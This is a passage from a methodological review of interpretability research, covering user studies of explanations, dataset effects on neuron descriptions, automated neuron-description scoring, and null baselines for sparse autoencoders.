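Results on the distinction task look more encouraging, but only when the model is correct. With Grad-CAM on birds, participants found the right class for 71.2% of the photographs the model classified correctly and 26.4% of those it misclassified. Participants may have looked for the class the model predicted and assumed it was right, which would give them the correct answer only when the model was correct. Kim and colleagues also asked which class the model had predicted, and participants identified it 69.2% of the time when the model was correct and 53.6% of the time when it was wrong.

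*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) argues that HIVE is unfair to prototype methods because it hides the similarity values and sorts the prototypes by class, which the models themselves do not do. Kim and colleagues made these changes because the full explanations overwhelmed people in pilot studies. The results for ProtoPNet and ProtoTree therefore apply to simplified explanations, and the full ones might work better for users who have the time and training to read them.

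### The mix of right and wrong predictions

Suppose a model is right on 90 photographs out of 100, and Ann accepts every prediction without looking at the explanations. She scores 90%. Ben studies the explanations, accepts 80% of the correct predictions and rejects 70% of the wrong ones. He judges 72 + 7 predictions correctly and scores 79%. If both behave the same way on a balanced set, with 50 correct predictions and 50 wrong ones, Ann scores 50% and Ben scores 75%. Ann scores higher than Ben on the first set because most of its predictions are correct, even though she notices none of the wrong ones.

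If *p* is the share of correct predictions in the evaluation subset, *a* the share of correct predictions that people accept, and *b* the share of wrong predictions that they accept, then:

accuracy = pa + (1 − p)(1 − b)

An explanation that only makes people more trusting leads them to accept more of the correct predictions and more of the wrong ones. If both acceptance rates rise by 10 percentage points, people's accuracy at judging whether predictions are correct rises by 8 points on a set where 90% of predictions are correct, and does not change on a set where half are correct.

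According to the supplementary material for *HIVE*, the bird classifier behind the Grad-CAM maps is 81.0% accurate. For the agreement task, however, Kim and colleagues showed each participant five correct predictions and five wrong ones. If 81% of the predictions shown had been correct and people had behaved the same way, participants would have scored about 65%, which is lower than the 81% they would have scored by accepting every prediction.

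For the distinction task, Kim and colleagues used only birds that ProtoPNet and ProtoTree had classified correctly, so the 54.5% for ProtoPNet is no evidence about whether people can notice its mistakes. They also cut the number of photographs per person to four for ProtoPNet because its explanations take so long to read.

A balanced set may also make people more suspicious, because errors are far more common in it than in most real use. If a paper reports *a* and *b* separately, readers can work out the accuracy for whatever mix of right and wrong predictions they expect, provided that people behave roughly the same way when the mix changes.

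### The no-explanation control

HIVE compares its participants' results with chance rather than with the results of people who saw no explanations. Kim and colleagues argue that with the class names hidden, a screen without an explanation would contain no relevant information. That is a good reason to use chance as the baseline for accuracy, but not for trust, because people with no relevant information may still lean towards accepting what a computer tells them. HIVE therefore shows that people accept most wrong predictions when they have these explanations, but it doesn't show that the explanations made them more trusting.

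To separate the effect of an explanation from the effect of the prediction, studies usually add a second group that does the same task with the prediction alone. Another way is to show participants the prediction first and the explanation afterwards. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports a study that did this with 27 people solving visual puzzles. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when participants saw the model's answer, and was 48.8% after they saw the explanation. Their confidence barely changed at the first step (3.66 to 3.61 out of 5), then rose to 3.81 at the second. Without the measurement between the two steps, the whole improvement in accuracy could have been mistaken for an effect of the explanations.

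### Predicting what the model will do

In forward simulation, people predict the model's output instead of judging it. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran such a test in four steps:

1. Participants study 16 examples with the true labels and the model's outputs.
2. They predict the model's outputs for 16 or 32 new inputs.
3. They study the same 16 examples again, now with explanations.
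4. They predict the outputs for the same new inputs again.

The improvement between steps 2 and 4 is the estimated effect of the explanations. Participants see no explanations for the new inputs because many explanations reveal the model's output. In the counterfactual version, participants see an input and the model's output, then predict what the model will do with an edited copy of that input. They do this first without an explanation of the original output and then with one.

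The mix of correct and incorrect outputs shown to participants also matters. One of the models labelled film reviews with 81% accuracy, so anyone who can tell a positive review from a negative one could predict its output 81% of the time without knowing anything about the model. Hase and Bansal therefore used equal numbers of correct and incorrect outputs.

Hase and Bansal tested five methods on film reviews and on a table of personal records, with 32 trained undergraduates who gave over 2,100 responses. LIME, which approximates the model near one input with a simple weighted sum, improved participants' predictions of the model's output on the table by 11.3 percentage points, with a margin of error of 8.8. A prototype method improved their counterfactual predictions by 9.5 points, with a margin of 8.6. None of the other comparisons showed a clear effect, but with margins of around 10 points,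 the study could have missed a modest benefit. Across 20 such comparisons, one would expect about one "significant" result even if no method worked. Part of any improvement could also come from seeing the 16 examples a second time, because the study had no group that studied them twice without explanations.

Participants also rated how well each explanation showed "why the system thought what it did". A combination of four methods was among the best rated on both kinds of data, but it improved participants' predictions on the tabular data by only 0.3 points. Across the counterfactual tests, Hase and Bansal found no evidence that higher ratings were associated with more correct predictions.

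Predicting a model's behaviour, known as simulation, is a different skill from spotting its errors. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) separates simulation from judging whether a given answer is correct, which is the decision users face. HIVE's question about which class the model had chosen was a kind of simulation test. For misclassified birds with Grad-CAM maps, participants did twice as well on this question as on finding the right class. A good simulation result supports the claim that people understand the model better, but doesn't show that they will catch its errors.

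Some researchers now replace the human participants with language models. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that these stand-ins can make predictions without using the explanations. Such studies need a control run without explanations, because if a stand-in predicts just as well without them, its accuracy is no evidence that they help.

### Explanations written by language models

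Chatbots usually explain their answers unprompted. The explanation gives reasons to think the answer is correct, but may have little to do with how the model reached it. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested such explanations on 308 American adults. Each answered eight yes-or-no style factual questions with help from a fictional chatbot that was right half the time. Its answers came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither.

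*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) used problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants had finished high school, so they could follow an explanation but could seldom check the answer themselves. Each participant judged four right and four wrong answers from the model DeepSeek R1.

| Study | What people saw besides the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
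|---|---|---|---|
| Kim, Vaughan and colleagues | Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| | Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| | Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| | Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |
| Palod and colleagues | Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| | Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| | Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |
| | The model's reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| | Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |

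In the first study, explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. Overall accuracy rose by about 3 percentage points, from 44.5% to 47.7%. If the chatbot had been right 90% of the time, the same behaviour would have raised accuracy by about 9 points, making the explanations look far more useful. Sources worked better because they made people more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones.

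In these figures, people with no explanation accepted wrong answers more often than right ones because of how the questions were selected. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues wrote 32 questions, tried them on 50 people, and kept the 12 that fewer than half answered correctly. That made participants need the chatbot, but it also selected questions whose wrong answers sound plausible. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues warn that the results may not carry over to easier questions.

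Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments are "persuasive but not informative". Their figures support this poorly for the traces, which raised acceptance of right answers by almost 15 points and left acceptance of wrong answers unchanged. The gap between the two acceptance rates, which measures how well people tell right from wrong, was 21 points with either a trace or two-sided arguments, against 6 with the answer alone. The study is also small, with 25 people per condition and four wrong answers per person, so the margin of error on a difference between two conditions is about 14 points. The drop in acceptance of wrong answers from 54.2% to 46.9% with two-sided arguments could therefore be chance.

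In a larger experiment, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026, *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*) asked 320 people to predict strangers' incomes or students' results with advice from GPT-4o. Explanations made people follow the advice more often but did not measurably change their accuracy. Much of the increase seemed to come from cases where the model's prediction was wrong.

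But explanations helped in another experiment by Cohen and colleagues, in which 80 people answered logic questions from the American law school admission test with a model that was right on 60% of them. When the model was wrong, 27.5% of responses were correct among people who saw only its answers, compared with 47.5% among people given explanations written by a language model. When the model was right, the explanations raised the share of correct responses from 62.5% to 89.2%. Overall accuracy rose from 48.5% to 72.5%, above the model's own 60%. The same kind of explanation brought no gain on visual puzzles.

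One possible reason is that readers can check each step of a logical argument against the question, but have to look up a claim about population figures to check it. The benefit of sources is consistent with this, as is a fact-checking experiment with 208 people, *Show me the evidence* (2026). *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that 64% of its participants opened both pieces of evidence for every claim, and that the evidence was their main basis for judging the model's answers.

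Researchers can also train a model to write useful explanations. In *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026) collected 21,263 judgements about whether a person or an AI had written a text. With hints from leading models, people were right 51.3% of the time. The researchers used the judgements to build a simulator of human decisions, then trained a language model to write hints that the simulator predicted would lead people to the right answer. In a new experiment, people who saw these hints were right 63.8% of the time, at least 8 percentage points more than any comparison group, including one that saw only the text. This is good evidence that the hints are useful, but not that they are faithful, because the training rewarded correct human decisions.

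### What a claim of usefulness needs

A claim that explanations help people needs participants who resemble the intended users, as well as a task with a right answer and a no-explanation control. Palod and colleagues asked people how familiar they were with each problem. Among those who thought they might solve it with more time, accuracy was higher with two-sided arguments than with the answer alone (64.0% against 47.4%). Among those who said they already knew the answer, accuracy was lower with the arguments (61.5% against 80.0%). These subgroups are small, but they show why a result from novices may not hold for experts. HIVE's participants knew little about machine learning, and Kim and colleagues suggest that it would be better to test a bird-identification tool with bird experts.

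A user study needs enough people and enough items. In HIVE, participants accepted 67.2% of wrong bird predictions with Grad-CAM and 57.6% with BagNet. With 50 people per method, this 9.6-point difference has a margin of error of about 10 points, so it doesn't establish that BagNet is better. More people would narrow the margin, but if they all saw the same ten photographs, the result might hold only for those ten. HIVE used ten sets of photographs per study and showed each set to five people. Palod and colleagues compromised by giving everyone the same four problems, which makes the conditions easy to compare, and drawing another four at random for each person.

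Researchers should also choose their analysis before they collect the data, because a study with several methods, datasets and measures can easily produce a false positive. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues used a pilot to estimate that they needed at least 300 participants, and registered their exclusion rules and statistical model in advance. Marusich and colleagues registered their tests of accuracy and overall reliance, but not their separate analysis of right and wrong predictions, which they label exploratory. Their finding about reliance on wrong predictions therefore needs to be tested again on new data.

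User studies don't have to be expensive. One of HIVE's Grad-CAM studies cost $70 for 50 participants, although designing the task and the screens took much more effort. Automatic scores are a poor substitute for these studies. Kim and colleagues computed three scores for how well a heat map covers the object, and found almost no correlation between those scores and participants' confidence in the prediction.

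### Research that needs no user study

Moshkovitz and colleagues call for more studies with people and criticize methods that claim to be useful to someone. They exempt research on model internals that aims mainly at scientific understanding. HIVE also leaves out methods for studying networks scientifically, because it focuses on help with decisions.

Skipping user studies is reasonable for claims about the model itself. If a researcher says that a unit responds to dates, or that a few components produce a certain behaviour, experiments on the model can show whether that is true. Asking people would add little, since they may like a false account or make good use of it. But many papers that make such claims also say the finding will help engineers debug models or auditors catch errors. Those are claims about what people can do, and testing them requires giving the finding to some engineers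 or auditors and comparing their work with that of colleagues who don't have it.

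## Neuron descriptions: how the chosen example texts change the explanation

A neuron in a language model produces one number, its activation, for each word or sentence the model processes. To learn what a neuron responds to, researchers usually run thousands of texts through the model, collect the ten or twenty with the highest activations, and look for what they have in common. If all of them mention dogs, the researchers describe the neuron as a dog detector. This description is a claim about the model itself, so they can test it without a user study. But the top texts are an extreme sample of the texts that activate the neuron, and they come from whichever collection the researchers happened to use.

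### One neuron in different datasets

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) repeated the procedure on four datasets: questions from Quora, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random subset of Wikipedia, and sentences from online novels. They ran all 624,712 sentences through BERT and recorded 768 final-layer activations for each.

For example, the sentences that most activated neuron 221 in the Quora data were questions about the meaning of songs, such as Eric Clapton's "Angel". In the question-answering passages, they began with a date and described an event, such as an RAF pilot ramming a German bomber in 1940. In the novels, they described characters taking out an object, such as a business card or a walkie-talkie. Someone who looked at only one of these datasets would have found a clear description of the neuron, but the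 description would have depended on the dataset.

To measure how common such patterns are, Bolukbasi and colleagues showed annotators sets of ten sentences. Each set contained the top sentences for a neuron, the top sentences for a random direction (a sum of all 768 activations with random weights), or sentences drawn at random. Two annotators judged each set. They knew which dataset it came from, but not whether it contained top sentences or randomly drawn ones.

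| How the ten sentences were selected | Sets | Both annotators saw a pattern | Annotators disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest activations of a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Highest values along a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| Random draw | 29 | 14% | 38% |

Annotators found patterns far more often in top sentences than in random ones, so they were not just imagining them. But they found patterns as often for random directions as for neurons. A clear theme in a neuron's top ten sentences is poor evidence that the neuron has a special role, because an arbitrary mixture of neurons would probably have a theme too.

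Bolukbasi and colleagues counted an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four datasets, but their sample was small. The neuron counts for the separate datasets add up to 25, which suggests that each neuron was counted once for every dataset in which annotators saw it. If so, the average may come from as few as eight different neurons.

The paper gives three explanations for the illusion. The first is that the datasets barely overlap in BERT's activation space, so each dataset's top sentences come from a different region. A simple classifier could tell from the activations which dataset a sentence came from. The second is that BERT gives similar sentences similar activations. If one question about a song has an extreme value on neuron 221, other questions about songs tend to have one too, even if the neuron does not track songs in general. The third is annotator error. One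 annotator reported 0.56 patterns per set and another 1.6.

Some meanings carried over from one dataset to another. For 915 common words and word fragments, Bolukbasi and colleagues checked whether a word became steadily more or less frequent as a neuron's activation rose. This happened for 23% to 30% of the pairs of neuron and word within a single dataset, but for only 1.9% in all four. Chance alone would produce almost none, so BERT seems to have some directions with a general meaning, although the top ten sentences from one dataset are not enough to identify them.

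### Automatic descriptions and their scores

Large models have too many neurons for people to inspect one by one. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, gave the job to GPT-4 and produced descriptions of all 307,200 neurons in an older model, GPT-2 XL. For each neuron, they followed three steps:

1. GPT-4 reads texts that strongly activate the neuron, along with the activation at each token (a word or part of a word), and writes a short description.
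2. GPT-4 receives only the description and some test texts, and predicts the activation at each token. This is called simulation.
3. The score is the correlation between the predicted and the real activations, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relationship.

The score depends on the test texts in step 2. Random texts represent the target population best, but most neurons activate so rarely that a small random sample may contain no strong activation to predict. Bills and colleagues therefore also used "top-and-random" scoring, which mixes random texts with the texts that activate the neuron most strongly. In their course notes *Automated Interpretability*, Atkinson and Feucht (2024) report that scores were quite low on random texts and more encouraging on the mixture.

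More than 1,000 descriptions scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly. OpenAI, where Bills and colleagues worked, took a score of 0.8 to mean that the description accounts for most of the neuron's "top-activating behavior", which is a narrower claim than saying that it describes the neuron's behavior as a whole.

### Precision and recall

A description can be too broad or too narrow. The research group EleutherAI gives the example of a unit that activates on the word "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word 'stop'" is too broad because it also fits many texts that don't activate the unit. The description "'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow because it misses the texts with "won't".

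Recall is the share of activating texts that match the description, so a narrow description has low recall. Precision is the share of matching texts that activate the neuron, so a broad description has low precision.

Suppose a corpus has 100,000 texts, and a neuron activates on 1,000 of them. A researcher reads the top 20, sees that all of them are rental contracts, and describes the neuron as responding to rental contracts. In fact only 300 of the 1,000 activating texts are rental contracts, and the corpus contains another 200 rental contracts that don't activate the neuron. The true recall is 300/1,000, or 30%, and the true precision is 300/500, or 60%. Two ways of choosing test texts give these results on average:

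| Texts tested | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Top 20, plus 20 random non-activating texts | 100% | almost 100% |
| 100 random activating texts, plus 100 random non-activating texts | 30% | about 99% |
| The whole corpus | 30% | 60% |

Drawing from all the activating texts corrects the estimate of recall but leaves the estimate of precision far too high. The 200 rental contracts that don't activate the neuron are among 99,000 non-activating texts, so a random sample of 100 will usually contain none of them. To estimate precision, the researcher should sample from all the rental contracts. Out of 100 drawn at random, about 60 would activate the neuron.

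Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) point out in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* that Bills and colleagues' scores have the same weakness. The scores they examined came from ten texts per neuron, five with top activations and five drawn at random. Suppose a neuron activates only on "2000", and its description is "the years 2000 and 2001". This is wrong about every "2001", but five random texts will rarely contain one, so the description can still get a perfect score.

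Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested how well different scores detect descriptions that are too broad. They took neurons with a well-matched concept and doubled the number of inputs labeled with that concept by adding the label to random inputs, which should lower a good score. Correlation fell for 99.9% of neurons when the test inputs were a uniform random sample, but for only 60% when half of them came from the neuron's top activations. Recall never fell, and it is all that researchers measure when they check just the top inputs. Studies with human raters typically do this, according to Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues in *Beyond Top Activations*.

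### Testing the best descriptions

Huang and colleagues tested 300 of GPT-4's descriptions, drawn at random from the roughly 1,700 that had scored at least 0.8. To find false positives, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit each description and put them into sentences, then checked whether the neuron activated. To find false negatives, they searched a large corpus for words that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether the description covered them.

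On average, the neurons activated on 64% of the phrases that fit their descriptions (precision), and the descriptions covered 50% of what activated the neurons (recall). For example, a neuron described as responding to days of the week activated on a sentence with "Wednesday" but not on one with "Thursday", and it also activated on a sentence about the Declaration of Independence. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, averaged 0.56. It was zero when Huang and colleagues paired descriptions with random neurons, so the descriptions do contain information about their neurons.

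These results differ from the original scores partly because Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero, however weak, whereas the original scores are correlations, which strong activations influence most. They also measured precision on sentences written by GPT-3.5, which may differ from the text GPT-2 XL was trained on. These choices make the test harsher, but they are appropriate for testing the claim that a neuron activates on a concept and on nothing else.

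The researchers also tested whether the neurons affect the model's output. For example, they recorded a neuron's activation on the prompt "The year after 2000 is", inserted that value while the model processed "The year after 2023 is", and checked whether the answer changed from 2024 to 2001. They ran similar tests on unit conversion, verb tenses and capital cities, changing between 1% and 100% of the neurons in a layer.

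On most tasks, neurons chosen by their descriptions had about as much effect as neurons chosen at random, though descriptions that mentioned numbers did better than chance. Neurons chosen by directly measuring which ones responded to the relevant words had a much larger effect on every task. Huang and colleagues found no task where changing a single neuron changed the model's behaviour in the expected way.

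This result refutes a stronger claim than Bills and colleagues made. Their descriptions cover what activates a neuron, and OpenAI listed as a limitation that they don't explain the neuron's downstream effects. Still, using the descriptions to choose which neurons to edit would work little better than choosing at random.

### How researchers choose the texts now

Most recent work describes learned features instead of neurons. A feature is a pattern in the activations that a second network has learned to detect. Researchers describe and score features in much the same way as neurons.

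The choice of texts matters when writing a description as well as when scoring it. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) wrote descriptions of more than 500 features from the most strongly activating examples, from random activating examples, and from examples spread evenly over ten levels of activation. They tested each description on 100 non-activating texts and 100 activating ones, ten from each level. In this test, called detection, a language model read the description and judged which texts would activate the feature.

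Descriptions written from only the top-activating examples were more concise and better at ruling out non-activating texts, but they did worse overall because they missed many of the weaker activations. Descriptions written from examples at all ten activation levels covered more of these, though some were too broad to be informative. Testing only on top examples would not have shown this difference in coverage.

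Even with a fixed selection rule, the result can depend on which texts are drawn. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) scored about 250 features from each of two language models, changing one part of the procedure at a time. Average detection scores on the smaller model were similar across four corpora, from 0.655 to 0.688, but the scores of individual features were much less stable. Across repeated draws of example texts from the same corpus, lasting differences between features explained only 18% of the variation in detection scores on the smaller model and 7% on the larger one. On three of the four scores tested, the ten best features from one draw overlapped with the ten best from another about as much as chance would predict.

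An average over many features may therefore be fairly reliable even when individual feature scores are not. A paper that discusses its best-scoring features in detail should first rescore them with a new draw of example texts. Van der Ben and colleagues also recommend reporting the corpus, how the example texts were selected, the number of draws and the model that wrote the descriptions.

Some researchers now sample texts from the whole range of activations. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses up to ten top examples plus five from each quarter of the range, and scores the descriptions on separate articles. Its test set includes random inactive texts and harder ones that activate a similar feature. The harder texts are more likely to expose an overly broad description. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) draws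 its activating test texts from four levels of activation and adds a null baseline by scoring each feature with a description written for a different feature.

Some recent papers still rely on the texts that activate a feature or neuron most strongly. In *ScopeSAE* (2026), GPT-4o rates 100 randomly drawn features after seeing only their top contexts. The random draw supports a claim about the average feature, but the ratings cover only each feature's strongest activations. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) has a language model compare rival descriptions of a neuron on texts that highly activate it, and instructs the model not to penalise a description for covering additional themes. This gives an advantage to descriptions that list many themes.

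Other researchers generate new texts from the description. *SAEExplainer* (2026) has a language model write five texts that should activate a feature and five neutral ones, and counts the description as faithful if the first group has the higher average activation. This test can catch a wrong description but rarely one that is too narrow. If a neuron responds to all pets and its description is "dogs", every text about dogs will activate it, and nobody will test a text about cats.

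Generated texts can still reveal problems that are hard to see in a corpus. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) identifies eight features with automatic scores above 0.9 that did not activate on any of the new texts written to resemble their examples. Three of the eight may have failed to activate because the new texts began with the words meant to activate them.

Better description scores do not guarantee that a feature is useful for changing a model's behaviour. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, compared 90 sets of learned features. The sets' average description scores correlated only weakly with how well their features could steer the model's output (rank correlation of about 0.30).

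### What top examples alone can support

A researcher who has inspected only a neuron's top 20 texts can say that the strongest activations in that dataset share a theme. To say that the neuron "detects rental contracts", the researcher also needs a random sample of activating texts to estimate the description's recall, a sample of rental contracts to estimate its precision, and a second dataset. Saying that the model uses the neuron to process contracts also requires an intervention on the neuron.

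Cost is seldom a good reason to test only the top texts. Paulo and colleagues estimated that detection scoring for 100,000 features, with 100 texts per feature, would cost $588 using an open model with 70 billion parameters.

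## Sparse autoencoders compared with partly random versions of themselves

Many researchers now describe features instead of neurons. These features usually come from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few components. Its appeal rests on the claim that these components are the model's own concepts. Nobody has a list of a model's concepts to compare against, so researchers rely on indirect scores. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) tested whether those scores fall when part of the autoencoder is random.

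### How a sparse autoencoder works

Gemma-2-2B, a small open language model from Google, represents each token at a given layer as a list of 2,304 numbers. An autoencoder approximates this list, x, as:

x ≈ Wz + b

Each column of W is a direction in the same 2,304 dimensions, z contains the amount of each direction to add, and b is a constant offset. In the autoencoders that Korznikov and colleagues trained on this model, W has 73,728 columns, but in their main comparison only about 160 entries of z are nonzero for a typical token. A feature is one column of W together with its entry in z. The encoder is the part of the network that computes z from x, and the decoder consists of W and b.

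Training minimises this loss, averaged over many activations:

‖x − (Wz + b)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second adds up the sizes of the entries of z, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets the balance between the two. Newer designs limit the active features more directly. TopK keeps the k largest entries for each token, BatchTopK keeps the largest entries across a batch of tokens, and JumpReLU sets any entry below a learned threshold to zero.

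The method is motivated by the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept its own direction and using only a few at a time. If the hypothesis is right, the columns of W might align with those directions. But the loss rewards only sparse and accurate reconstruction, which many sets of directions can provide.

Researchers usually offer four scores as evidence that an autoencoder has found the right set:

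| Score | How it works | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Fraction of variance explained | Compare Wz + b with x | How much of the activation the autoencoder preserves |
| Automatic interpretability | A language model describes a feature, then predicts which texts activate it | Whether a short description fits the feature's activations |
| Sparse probing | Find the feature that best separates texts with a concept from texts without it, and classify new texts with that feature alone | Whether some single feature tracks the concept |
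| Causal editing | Replace some of the feature values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo" | Whether the model then places Paris in Japan but still says that Parisians speak French |

The last three scores have a baseline of about 0.5, not zero. Guessing gets 0.5 on the interpretability and probing tests. An edit that did nothing would also get about 0.5, because the editing score averages one part for changing the intended fact and one for leaving other facts alone.

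### A test with 3,200 known features

Korznikov and colleagues first made artificial activations whose true features they knew. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions as the features and built each activation by adding up about 20 of them in random amounts. Then they trained four designs of autoencoder, giving each the correct number of features and the correct average number of active ones. To measure recovery, they found the column of W closest to each true feature and calculated the cosine similarity between the two, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.

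In the simpler version of the test, all the features were equally common. TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and a design called Matryoshka recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance. For BatchTopK, only three of the 3,200 true features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any column.

The more realistic version made some features far more common than others, as in language. The most common appeared in about one activation in 16, and the rarest in about one in 316,000. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features, while the other three recovered only 7–9%, almost all of them among the most common.

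The frequencies of the features help to explain how an autoencoder can miss so many of them and still reconstruct well. In this distribution, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all occurrences, and the rarer half account for less than 1%. The reconstruction score gives more weight to common features, while the recovery rate counts every feature equally. Missing the rare ones may not matter for a rough summary of an activation, but it matters a lot to someone looking for a rare and dangerous behaviour.

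Reconstruction can sometimes be useful for comparing designs. Korznikov and colleagues also ran the four designs on SynthSAEBench, a synthetic benchmark with correlated features. With 20 active features, TopK explained 90% of the variance and had an average similarity of 0.64 to the true features, while BatchTopK explained 80% and had an average similarity of 0.32. The four designs ranked in the same order on both measures. If one design reconstructs better than another, that may therefore be weak evidence that it also recovers the true features better, although a high reconstruction score alone is not evidence of recovery.

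### Three partly frozen autoencoders

On a real language model the true features are unknown, so Korznikov and colleagues used null baselines instead. They trained three restricted versions of each autoencoder:

- **Frozen decoder.** The columns of W stay at their random starting values, and only the rest of the network learns.
- **Soft-frozen decoder.** The columns can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.
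- **Frozen encoder.** The directions that the encoder uses to detect features stay random, while the activation thresholds and the decoder learn.

These are the results for BatchTopK on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, averaged over three training runs:

| Version | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
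| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The paper's abstract reports that the baselines "match" fully trained autoencoders on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), probing (0.69 against 0.72) and editing (0.73 against 0.72). These scores come from more than one baseline, since the frozen decoder scored 0.69 on probing and the soft-frozen decoder scored 0.73 on editing. The abstract does not specify which baseline scored 0.87 on interpretability, and the nearest figure in the body is 0.88, for the soft-frozen decoder.

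No baseline matches the trained autoencoder on everything. The frozen decoder comes closest on probing but gets 0.55 on editing, which is not much better than doing nothing. The soft-frozen decoder does as well as the trained version on editing, but on probing its advantage over guessing is more than a quarter smaller than the trained version's.

### How much the closest baseline can learn

The soft-frozen decoder is less random than its name suggests. If d₀ is a column's random starting direction, a column that has moved as far as the rule allows is:

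d = 0.8d₀ + 0.6u

Here d₀ and u are perpendicular and each have length 1, so d also has length 1 (0.8² + 0.6² = 1). Training can point u in any direction within the other 2,303 dimensions. A random direction in a space this large typically has a cosine similarity of only about 0.02 with any given concept, but training can raise the column's similarity to about 0.6 by pointing u at the concept.

Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance that any of the 73,728 columns can reach an arbitrary concept is below 10⁻³¹⁵, and conclude that the baseline's strong scores cannot come from learning meaningful directions. The calculation rules out columns that point exactly at the concept, but columns that point partly at it are still possible and may be enough for a good score.

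Their own results with stricter limits show how much a little learning contributes. The first and last rows here are the fully trained and the fully frozen decoder, and all the versions started from directions drawn uniformly at random:

| Minimum similarity to the start | Longest possible learned part | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | No limit | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
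| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| 1 (frozen) | 0 | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |

A learned part no longer than 0.31 closes about 60% of the reconstruction gap between the frozen and the fully trained decoder, and about 75% of the editing gap. This weakens the argument that random directions are as good as learned ones. It supports the narrower conclusion that a good editing score is no evidence that a column points exactly at a concept, because columns that are still mostly random also score well.

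The limit barely changes probing scores, probably because probing doesn't use the decoder directly. Probing and interpretability scores both depend on when a feature is active, which the encoder determines. The encoder trains freely in both decoder baselines, so their good results on these two scores don't show that random activation patterns would do as well.

The frozen encoder is a better null baseline for probing and interpretability, and it does worse on both. Its probing score of 0.64 is 0.14 above guessing, compared with 0.22 for the trained version, and only about 30% of its features have an interpretability score above 0.7. It still does much better than guessing, partly because its input is the activations of a trained language model. Bolukbasi and colleagues found that even random directions in BERT's activations often have a recognisable theme. The size of the dictionary also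 helps, since some of its tens of thousands of features will track a concept by chance, and probing selects the best one.

### The models, features and training runs behind the result

The experiments with real activations cover layers 12 and 19 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 16 of Llama-3-8B. Korznikov and colleagues varied the average number of active features from 80 to 320. They did one training run per setting, except at 160, where they repeated the runs three times. To measure interpretability, they scored 200 randomly drawn features per version, in a single run. If scores vary between features with a standard deviation of 0.1, the difference between two versions' average scores has a margin of error of about ±0.02, as large as the gap between 0.88 and 0.90.

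The fully trained autoencoder was significantly better than the frozen variants in all 30 comparisons (three layers, two designs and five variants) on variance explained, in 21 on probing and in 20 on editing. Without the soft-frozen decoder, it was significantly better in 19 of 24 comparisons on probing and 20 of 24 on editing, though these include the weaker of two ways of drawing the random directions. With only three runs of each version, a non-significant difference is not evidence that the two versions are equal.

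The editing test also provides little information about two of the three layers. On layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B and on Llama-3-8B, even the fully trained autoencoders scored only 0.51 to 0.53. One autoencoder with a frozen decoder on Llama-3-8B explained none of the variance and scored exactly 0.5 on probing, yet it scored 0.485 on editing. The other baselines' similarity to the trained autoencoders therefore mainly shows that the test isn't working on those layers.

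It remains unclear whether the results hold for much larger models, far fewer active features, or related tools such as transcoders, which imitate a layer's computation instead of reconstructing its activations. Computing time is not much of an obstacle to running the baselines elsewhere, since each autoencoder took about 12 hours on one graphics processor. Korznikov and colleagues recommend training all three baselines alongside any new design and examining the gap on each score separately. They describe their findings as a criticism of how researchers evaluate sparse autoencoders, not a rejection of the method.

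### Features found in random transformers

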